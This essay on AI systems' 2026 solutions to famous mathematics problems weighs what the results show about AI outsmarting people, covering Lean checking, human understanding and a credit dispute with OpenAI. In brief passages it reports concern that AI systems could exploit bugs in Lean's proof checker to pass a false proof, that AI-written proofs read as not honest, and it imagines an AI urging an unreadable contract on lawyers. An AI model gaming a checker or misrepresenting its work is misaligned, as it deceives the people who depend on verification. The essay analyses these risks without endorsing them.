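In the reply, though, Patel concedes that a machine may be able to solve famous problems without being able to pose good ones. One might have expected the two abilities to go together, since people who settled famous problems have often been good at posing them too. If they need not, solving even the most famous problems is little evidence of an ability to work out what the problem is, and getting one's way against people may depend heavily on that ability. The concession doesn't undermine Patel's argument about AI research, but it weakens the direct argument from proving theorems to outsmarting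 people.

Ord says there is "very little evidence either way" on whether the missing abilities are beyond AI, partly because nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking. He allows that AI may acquire them very quickly. He published the essay in August, before the two Millennium results.

Before the Riemann proof, Sanderson suggested that how much one of those results should count depends on the kind of solution. A proof might connect existing bodies of knowledge, which one would expect a language model to be good at and which has little to do with most office work. Or it might need a new theory. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem connected the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms, and people had to build both before they could ask the question that linked them. Sanderson would be surprised if an AI's ability to build theories like those were limited to mathematics.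 Nobody can yet tell which kind the Riemann proof is, so it may become stronger or weaker evidence as people come to understand it.

### What a famous problem stands for

On September 11, days after OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, posted the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists begin by accepting that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, which is understanding. Their claim is about the purpose of mathematics, not about whether AI is really intelligent.

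The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods. Other mathematicians then discussed the solution and simplified it until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists object that AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and often announce solutions in a rush, which leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the earlier work behind them. They fear that mass-produced verdicts of "true" or "false" could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Benjamin Collas (2026) had made the main point more bluntly in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, where he called theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product".

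None of this is about whether AI could outsmart people, but one can use it to build an argument about that. A suntan became weaker evidence that somebody had spent time outdoors once shops sold tans in bottles, although the tans looked much the same. Similarly, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of deep insight as long as nobody could get one any other way. If machines can solve such problems without deep insight, we should infer less from their solutions than from a person's.

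Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives some reason to think that AI systems can prove theorems without working as people do. Gowers, a Fields medallist, leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by understanding how people do it. He writes that language models can now clearly prove such theorems without any of the group's insights, so one of the main motivations for the work has disappeared. Some mathematicians want to understand things mainly so that they can solve problems, while others want to solve problems mainly so that they can understand things. Gowers declined to sign the letter because he did not want to suggest that either temperament was wrong.

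For the question of outsmarting, though, it may not matter how a system gets its results. Someone who loses money to a trading program loses it whether or not the program understands markets. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual could fully absorb the thousands of pages behind the classification of finite simple groups. Nguyen was defending AI in mathematics, but his argument also implies that a machine could be useful, or dangerous, without any insight that we would recognise.

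In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that asking whether a computer can think was no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. Avigad, who directs an institute for reasoning technology in mathematics, finds the recent progress in theorem-proving astounding and complains mainly that it crowds out other uses of AI. He calls it "misguided to think of mathematicians as competing with AI", since we don't compete with our cars to see who can go faster. This is sensible advice about tools that do what their owners want, but it is less helpful for a system that might work against us, which could be dangerous whether or not it really thinks.

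Tao's position shows that one can sign the declaration and still take the danger seriously. In March, Klowden and Tao thought deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI, which turned out to be wrong within months. They hesitated to call even substantial help from AI "genuinely intelligent thought", but they wrote that the success of such mechanical methods would oblige us to reconsider what intelligence is and how to measure it. Five days after the medallists' declaration, Tao's blog carried a guest post by Ben Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Green announced that 42 mathematicians in the society had written to its president that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. He thought mathematicians could see this more clearly than most scientists, and Tao added that he supported the letter.

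The other reply in Proofs and Prompts is by Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at the rest of mathematics. The best answer is that developers can check a proof but can't yet check whether a question is deep or an explanation illuminating. If that is right, the arguments from Ord's essay and from the declaration both depend on the argument about answer keys. The three arguments are then less independent than they seem, and a good way of training models on things that nobody can check would weaken them all.

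## What counts as solving a problem

Both sides assume that AI systems solved the problems. This is true of the famous results of 2026, but people also use "solved" for much smaller achievements, and once, in 2025, they used it when there was no new mathematics at all. Five questions help to distinguish these cases, ordered roughly from the minimum requirement for a solution to the most demanding.

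| Question about the announcement | What a good answer shows about the solver |
|---|---|
| Is there a proof, or only numerical signs of one? | It can settle cases that nobody could check one by one |
| Does the proof settle the statement people meant? | It solved the problem itself and not an easier relative |
| Was the answer already in print? | If not, it did more than look the answer up |
| Who or what has checked it? | It got through a long argument without a fatal mistake |
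| Does anyone understand it? | If so, people can judge what kind of ability it took |

### A proof, or only signs of one

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Because a pattern can fail after many successes, mathematicians don't accept numerical evidence as a solution, however much of it there is. Such evidence also reveals little about the system that produced it, since ordinary computers have run these checks for decades.

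Landau–Siegel zeros are hypothetical points at which certain functions that number theorists use to study the primes would equal zero. If they existed, the primes would behave very strangely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, numerical checks made them seem unlikely, but nobody could prove that they don't exist, although Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying. In October, OpenAI released a proof that there are none. The proof covers infinitely many functions, so the model had to find a reason that applies to all of them.

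Finding a single counterexample may take much less ingenuity than writing a proof. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search for exceptions and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. This settled a conjecture almost 200 years old, but the computer had only done arithmetic. So when a counterexample settles a problem, it is worth asking whether a plain search could have found it.

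### The statement people meant

The unit-distance result of May was also a counterexample. Erdős asked how many pairs of dots on a flat surface can be exactly the same fixed distance apart, such as one inch. Four dots at the corners of a square with one-inch sides give four such pairs. Pushing the square sideways into a diamond until its shorter diagonal is also an inch long gives five. Six is impossible on flat paper because all four dots would have to be an inch from one another, as at the corners of a triangular pyramid with one-inch edges. With seven dots, the best arrangement is a regular hexagon with one-inch sides and a dot in the middle, which gives twelve pairs.

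The model disproved Erdős's conjecture that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of dots, *n*, but it did not determine how fast the maximum grows. A week later, Senger (2026) described the remaining gap in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Sawin's construction gives about *n*^1.014 pairs, and the best upper limit, which dates from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3). For a trillion dots, these are about 1.5 trillion and 10,000 trillion pairs.

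So the model settled the conjecture completely but the wider question only in part. The conjecture seems to be what Erdős cared about. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom recalls that in 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and later raised this to $500. Bloom thinks the AI has unambiguously solved a $500 problem. Other cases are more contentious. With the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, it matters whether an outside force acts on the fluid.

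A plain search through arrangements of dots could not have found this counterexample, so the model needed an argument. Alon and colleagues worked out a simplified version of the model's construction with explicit numbers and got an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. With that exponent, *n* needs about 5 × 10^36 digits before the formula gives even 2*n* pairs.

Timothy Gowers had a revealing reaction to the news. He first misheard it, thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof and was relieved. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, he thought, whereas he could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying lots of things and eventually getting lucky. (He did not say that this had happened.)

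Gowers then tried to make the difference measurable. His group has discussed judging the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without a hint of *k* bits, the expert can still try all 2^*k* possible hints, so a ten-bit hint saves a search through 1,024 possibilities and a forty-bit hint saves a search through about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is a hint of about one bit, or rather more because so few people expected one to exist. Another hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid, and Sawin suggested a further one about which number systems to try. Gowers had the impression that the full set would be fairly short. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a considerably longer set, because it involved several surprising ideas.

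Even so, he called the result a milestone. He would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. No earlier proof by AI had come close to that standard. He also bet that progress was not about to level off, and events that autumn supported his bet.

Bloom gives a similar explanation for why people had missed the construction. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, think it worthwhile to explore other number systems, and know enough class field theory (an advanced part of number theory) to see that existing theorems would finish the job. If one specialist in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. On this account, the model showed unusual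 breadth and patience, but it is less clear that it showed unusual depth.

### An answer already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. He deleted the post after Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called it a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

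Finding those papers was still useful because Bloom had missed them, and it takes some mathematical understanding to recognise that an old theorem answers a question phrased differently. But a good librarian with the right training could have found them. The announcement was exciting because it suggested that GPT-5 could solve a problem everyone else had failed to solve, and finding the papers is no evidence of that.

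A model can also reproduce an answer from its training data without anyone recognising the source, which is harder to detect. The First Proof project avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have solved privately and never published. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade four AI systems' attempts at ten such problems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a correct solution. In one case, a model impressed the referees by using a different strategy from the human one.

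Solving the First Proof problems is therefore good evidence of original work, but it is weaker evidence of outsmarting humans, because somebody had already solved each one and most mathematicians had never had the chance to try. Solving a famous open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis would be stronger evidence of that, because many people have tried it and any earlier accepted proof would be widely known.

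### What a Lean check guarantees

Someone also has to check that the proof is right. In May, mathematicians did this by reading it, which can be slow and unpleasant when an AI wrote the text. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right", and that the systems somehow do not write honestly. Reading very long proofs is hopeless, so people rely on Lean to check them.

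If Lean accepts a proof and the checker has no bug, the statement, exactly as typed, follows from the axioms the proof uses, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice, which lets one pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. Authors can also add their own. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and Lean would accept the proof. A careful check therefore includes listing every axiom the theorem depends on.

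A statement typed into Lean can differ from the intended one in a way that is easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right at first glance, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. This slip makes the theorem impossible to prove, but a different slip could make a theorem trivially easy to prove.

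An expert would spot the mistake about Fermat in seconds. Other theorems need thousands of lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the most intricate ones were correct.

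Saying that a result comes with Lean code is an even weaker claim. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from partway through the argument.

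None of these worries applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the archive was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. A day after the release, they declared "full confidence" in the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a second checker found no error in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind them.

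The checkers themselves could still have a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI systems became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's core, and that people began to wonder whether a system might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. He had not seen any AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He had also just written a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound, and it accepted the Riemann proof too.

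A successful Lean check shows that the finished argument has no fatal mistake, which is remarkable in something so long. It shows less about whether the solver can notice its own mistakes, because an AI system can run Lean while it works and repair whatever Lean rejects. The unit-distance disproof is better evidence of that ability. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and they found it valid. The ability matters to whether AI could outsmart people, because nobody can use Lean to check a negotiating plan before trying it.

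### Checked but not understood

Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018, and the formula is off by only 38,263. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one has counted to, which for a trillion is a million. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this the best possible control over the error. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He thought that, apart from some trivial exceptions, the function equals zero only at points on a single line.

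Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note and released the 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. According to Pagel, Alpöge estimates that a human-readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages. He has said that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used towards the end.

Other people have started to work out what the proof does. By November 22 Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it did not prove. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. This version passed the same kinds of checks, but it is still far from an explanation.

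Some mathematicians think that this falls short of a solution. Within a day of the announcement, the Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It added that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The checks have since confirmed the proof's correctness about as well as is possible for any proof, but they don't help anyone understand it.

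The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the million dollars, and a Lean check alone is not enough to win it. The institute's rules require a solution to appear in a refereed journal or the like, stand for at least two years and gain broad acceptance, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects reaching "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It concedes that its rules come from a time when formal checking was much less developed, but argues that the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

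### Whether an unreadable proof is weaker evidence

A proof nobody understands should arguably count for less, because people can't yet tell what it took to find it. Experts have tended to become less impressed as they understood more. Bloom writes that he was slightly less surprised by the unit-distance result when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, extension of Erdős's. After OpenAI ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, mathematicians posted simpler and simpler proofs within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. One, by the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, is three pages long. The Riemann proof may also seem less impressive once people understand it, but nobody can yet tell how many hints an expert would have needed to find it.

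This weakens the evidence only modestly, if at all. A short proof can be very hard to find the first time, just as a six-digit combination can be hard to guess, and Barreto and the others were simplifying an argument they knew existed. Understanding the Riemann proof could also make people more impressed, if it turns out to contain a new theory of the kind Sanderson described.

The opposite view is that a system has the ability to solve a problem whether or not anyone can follow its work. This view is better for judging whether a system can outsmart people, because a plan can succeed against someone who never understands it.

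The lack of understanding might even be a reason for more concern. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. A company would be in the same position if its AI system drafted a 10,000-page contract that its lawyers couldn't follow and assured them that the terms were excellent. The lawyers could refuse to sign, so work that nobody understands gives an AI system power over people only if they act on it anyway. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day without trusting whoever wrote it because Lean had checked it, but the lawyers would have no such check for the contract.

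## The fluid-equation results of 2025 and 2026

Almost nobody can yet follow the Riemann proof, so it is hard to say what kind of ability produced it. The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 is easier to study because mathematicians have since rewritten the argument for human readers, OpenAI has published an account of how its agents found it, and the two people who had come closest beforehand have given their own account.

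### The equations and the four versions of the problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. For an incompressible fluid, with its density set to 1, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*

∇·*u* = 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *u* | The fluid's velocity, which varies from place to place and over time |
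| ∂*u*/∂*t* | How quickly the velocity changes at a fixed point |
| (*u*·∇)*u* | The further change that a bit of fluid undergoes because it moves to a place where the flow is different |
| −∇*p* | The push from high pressure towards low pressure |
| *ν*∆*u* | Viscosity, or internal friction: *ν* is a positive constant, and ∆*u* compares the velocity at a point with the average around it |
| *f* | Any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller |

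The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The acceleration needs two terms because a parcel can speed up even when the speed at every fixed point stays the same, as a leaf does when it floats into a narrower part of a river. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as out of it.

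The term (*u*·∇)*u* contains the velocity twice, so doubling the speed everywhere quadruples this term but only doubles the viscous term. A fast enough flow might therefore speed itself up more quickly than friction can even out the flow. The question is whether this can make the speed infinite somewhere in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or singularity. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations stop describing them.

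A function is smooth if one can take its rate of change, then the rate of change of that, and so on forever, without meeting a jump or an infinity. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a solution that starts smooth always stays smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It lists four statements, and proving any one of them would count as a solution.

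| Version | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open space | None | Every smooth starting motion stays smooth forever |
| B | Periodic box | None | The same |
| C | Open space | A smooth force is allowed | For some smooth start and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | Periodic box | A smooth force is allowed | The same |

In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. In open space, the fluid's total energy must also stay finite.

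A and C could both be true, because A is about fluids with no external force acting on them, while C allows a carefully chosen force. Two people could then each meet the Clay Institute's wording with answers that seem to contradict each other.

### Why a force does not make it easy

In version C, the force has to stay smooth at every moment, including the moment when the speed becomes infinite. This rules out the trivial solution of pushing the fluid infinitely hard.

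OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that one can always find some force *f* by picking any incompressible motion, putting it into the equation, and defining *f* as whatever is left over. The hard part is choosing a motion that becomes infinite while *f* stays smooth.

A much simpler equation shows how this is possible. Suppose a speed *v* grows as 1/(1 − *t*), so that it becomes infinite at time 1. At *t* = 0.99 the speed is 100 and is increasing at a rate of 10,000. If only the force *f* can change the speed, so that d*v*/d*t* = *f*, the force must be 10,000 at that moment and grow without limit as *t* approaches 1. But if the speed also contributes to its own growth, so that d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + *f*, the force can be zero throughout, because d*v*/d*t* and *v*² remain equal as they both grow without limit.

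OpenAI's solution achieves a similar cancellation in a spinning column of fluid. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes upwards and downwards, and it spins faster as it moves in, as a skater does when pulling in their arms. The column shrinks, its radius slightly faster than its height. Whenever the time left before the speed becomes infinite falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks by a factor of 10 and the speed grows by slightly more than a factor of 10. The column's volume is then about 1,000 times smaller and the square of its speed about 100 times larger, so its energy falls to about a tenth even as its speed grows without limit.

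The column and the calmer fluid far away each nearly satisfy the equations on their own, but in the ring-shaped region between them, joining the two flows leaves an imbalance that only an infinite force could make up. OpenAI's proof fills this ring with small, rapidly alternating pulses. Their average velocity around the ring is zero, but they still carry momentum. If fluid moving outwards has a little extra spin and fluid moving inwards has a little less, both movements add to the outward transfer of spin. The pulses take their energy from the surrounding flow, so a tiny force is enough to start each one, and viscosity later damps it. Together they cancel the part of the imbalance that would have become infinite.

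The final construction starts with fluid at rest and applies a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and eventually stops. This proves version C, and a small adaptation proves version D.

### What Google DeepMind found in 2025

A year earlier, the most prominent use of AI on this problem was *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), in which Wang, Bennani and colleagues looked for blow-ups in three simpler fluid equations without any outside force. Many of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and another member, Tristan Buckmaster, was a mathematician at New York University.

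The team wanted to get closer to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had simulated an apparent blow-up of the Euler equations in a cylinder, and Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved with computer assistance that it was real. But the wall of the cylinder contributes to that blow-up. Mathematicians expected any blow-up in open space to be unstable, so that the slightest change in the starting motion or rounding error in a simulation would prevent it.

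Wang and colleagues used rescaled coordinates to avoid simulating the motion. These coordinates work like a camera that zooms in as fast as the blow-up shrinks, with the film slowed as the final moment approaches. If the blow-up keeps the same shape at every scale, the film becomes a still picture. In the simple example above, 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite, but multiplying it by the remaining time, 1 − *t*, always gives 1. A number *λ* sets the rate of zooming, and only certain values of *λ* allow a smooth picture, so the task is to find such a value and the picture that goes with it.

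The team represented the picture with a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs the state of the fluid there. A program trains the network without examples of correct answers. It puts the outputs into the rescaled equations, measures the difference between the two sides, called the residual, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The team also built in what they already knew about the solution, such as its symmetries and how it must fade at great distances.

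Training like this usually stalls well before the answer is accurate enough to support a proof. An earlier network for one of these equations had an error of about 1 in 1,000. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual training method, which reduces the error in many small steps, with a high-precision Gauss–Newton optimiser. At each step, this optimiser estimates how adjusting the network would change each error, then solves for the adjustment that should reduce the total error most. Further rounds of training refined the result.

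The simplest of the three equations is a one-dimensional model named after Córdoba, Córdoba and Fontelos. For that one, the team reduced the residuals of two known solutions to about 10^−13, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and found a third with a residual of about 10^−7. For the porous-media equation, which describes fluid seeping through soil or rock, they found one stable blow-up and three unstable ones, with residuals between 10^−11 and 10^−8. For the Boussinesq equations, which model atmospheric flows and behave much like the Euler equations in a cylinder, they confirmed the stable solution and found three unstable ones, with residuals between 10^−8 and 10^−7.

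They also noticed that, in the porous-media equation, *λ* for the *n*-th unstable solution is close to 1/(1.1459*n* + 0.9723), which gives about 0.47, 0.31 and 0.23 for the first three. The formula gives about 0.18 for a fourth, which is a good starting point for the next search. A similar formula fits the Boussinesq solutions. The *n*-th solution is also unstable in *n* independent ways. This was encouraging because mathematicians expect the most unstable blow-ups to be the fastest, and a fast enough blow-up might be over before viscosity could stop it.

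The team had found extremely accurate approximations, though someone who read only the title could easily think it had shown that fluids blow up. Proving that an exact solution lies near an approximation takes a separate argument, and only the two solutions with residuals near 10^−13 had the precision that the team considered necessary for such an argument. None of the solutions was for the Navier–Stokes equations, and the ones most relevant to Euler still needed a wall. Nobody had an accepted solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem by the end of 2025, and Quanta Magazine still counted it among six unsolved Millennium problems when OpenAI made its announcement in September 2026.

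The work is an impressive use of a neural network, but it is hardly evidence that AI can outsmart people, because specialists designed the network to represent one solution of one equation and it could do nothing else. By June 2026 this approach no longer seemed clearly the best. Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, reported new results that challenged AI's promise in this field and suggested "a more human path forward".

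### Two mathematicians who added a force

Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University in Madrid, began developing a different method in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, under Diego Córdoba. The method used no computers. According to Quanta Magazine, Córdoba likes to say, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." The method also used an outside force, which most other groups were then trying to do without.

The strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) is to start from an ordinary, gentle flow *u*₁ with a smooth force *f*₁, then add a much finer ripple *u*₂ that appears only shortly before the blow-up time. The new flow *u*₁ + *u*₂ needs a slightly different force, *f*₁ + *f*₂. The next step adds a still finer ripple *u*₃ even closer to the blow-up time, and so on indefinitely. If the ripples are large and the changes to the force are tiny,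 the flow can become infinite while the force stays smooth.

A ripple can become large without a large force because most of its growth comes from the flow underneath. Tao (2026) explained in a Mastodon post that the coarse flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple takes over the coarse flow's role, just in time to amplify the next ripple.

The difficulty is that the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth. Suppose each new piece of the force is 100 times weaker than the last but has ripples 10 times finer. Each time we take a rate of change, we multiply a piece's size by its fineness. The slopes therefore shrink only 10-fold from one piece to the next, the rates of change of the slopes don't shrink at all, and the rates of change of those grow 10-fold. The total force is finite but not smooth. For it to be smooth, the pieces have to shrink faster than any fixed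 power of their fineness grows.

By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. They also proved it for the porous-media equation with a smoother force, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe as smooth in space but only bounded in time. The remaining problem was to prove blow-up for harder equations with a force that is smooth in both space and time.

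Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster took up this programme as a private collaboration, although Alpöge worked for Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year and then very fast in August. That month they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Boussinesq equations and for the three-dimensional Euler equations, and by August 22 they had checked the Euler proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first version a model wrote "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two were still trying to make it readable when they released it on the night of September 7.

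Tao thought that their method had a good chance of working for Navier–Stokes too, and that somebody could probably solve the problem soon. So at least one leading expert thought it was close to solved just before OpenAI's announcement, which makes the result somewhat less surprising. The last step was not necessarily easy, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working around the clock and had not completed it. They believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but had not finished checking it.

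### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI announced its solution about 12 hours later. According to OpenAI, the work began on September 1, when its staff heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since August 28, and its results were so good that they decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and some easier problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove A or B while others worked on C or D, so nobody at OpenAI had to know in advance whether smoothness or blow-up was the right answer.

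One of the easier problems was whether solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that blow-up can occur. This surprised the staff, who decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available.

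Staff then encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others. The group that succeeded, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, had received such guidance. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

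On this account, the staff acted like the director of a large laboratory who knows little about fluids. They chose the problems, noticed which project was going well, moved resources to it and made sure the teams heard about each other's progress. The ideas they passed around came from the agents. The staff's management was a real contribution, but it didn't include showing the agents how to build a vortex. An AI system that wanted to get its way against people would need to do this management itself.

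The Euler result may be better evidence than the more famous Navier–Stokes result. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took as many as 880,000 if all 10,000 agents ran throughout. It also came before the staff began passing ideas between groups. It involved no outside force, so it settled the version of the problem that most experts cared about. It also implies a forced result like Alpöge and Buckmaster's, because a force of zero is smooth.

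The written Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that it does not correspond to the proof in Lean. An AI system that translates ordinary mathematical prose into Lean has to resolve the prose's ambiguities, and Hansen proves that no general procedure can always do this correctly. The theorem still stands, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but that check doesn't verify the written argument, so people had to examine it separately.

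Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have done much of this work. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they rebuilt the column and the flow around it in a form other mathematicians can read, and added a simpler model to explain the innermost part. They called OpenAI's work a major advance and claimed no original contribution. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), deals with the pulses.

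People can now read the proof and begin to judge what finding it required. OpenAI's paper cites precedents for several of its main ingredients. Earlier work had described how waves grow on a moving background, when a rotating flow becomes unstable, and how rapid oscillations can supply a missing stress. The agents had to work out that these ideas could be combined, choose a column with exactly the right proportions, and carry out a huge calculation in which all the infinite quantities cancelled. This is closer to the first of Sanderson's two kinds of solution, which connects existing knowledge, than to the kind that needs a new theory, though the connections are very elaborate and nobody had made them before.

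### The dispute over what the model had seen

Buckmaster reports two different descriptions of how the model reached its result, and the difference affects how much credit the model deserves. He says OpenAI staff first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement, and told Alpöge that it had needed "very little human input". During a call on September 6, he learned that a whole team had been working on the problem, had started with easier ones, and had used an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's published account agrees with this later description. If the later description is right, the first was badly misleading, which is a good reason to wait for details before drawing conclusions from an announcement.

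He was also suspicious because OpenAI had solved the version of the problem with a force. Almost nobody else was working on that version, and he thought a model was unlikely to choose it within days of receiving the problem. He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and says he got no answer, though he stressed that he did not know whether it had. He also described pressure from OpenAI over how to announce the results and who should be an author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

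OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped to improve its models, although it thinks this unlikely. It says it approached the pair because it thought they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and it wanted to recognise their priority. It has since acknowledged that they were the first to show that the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up.

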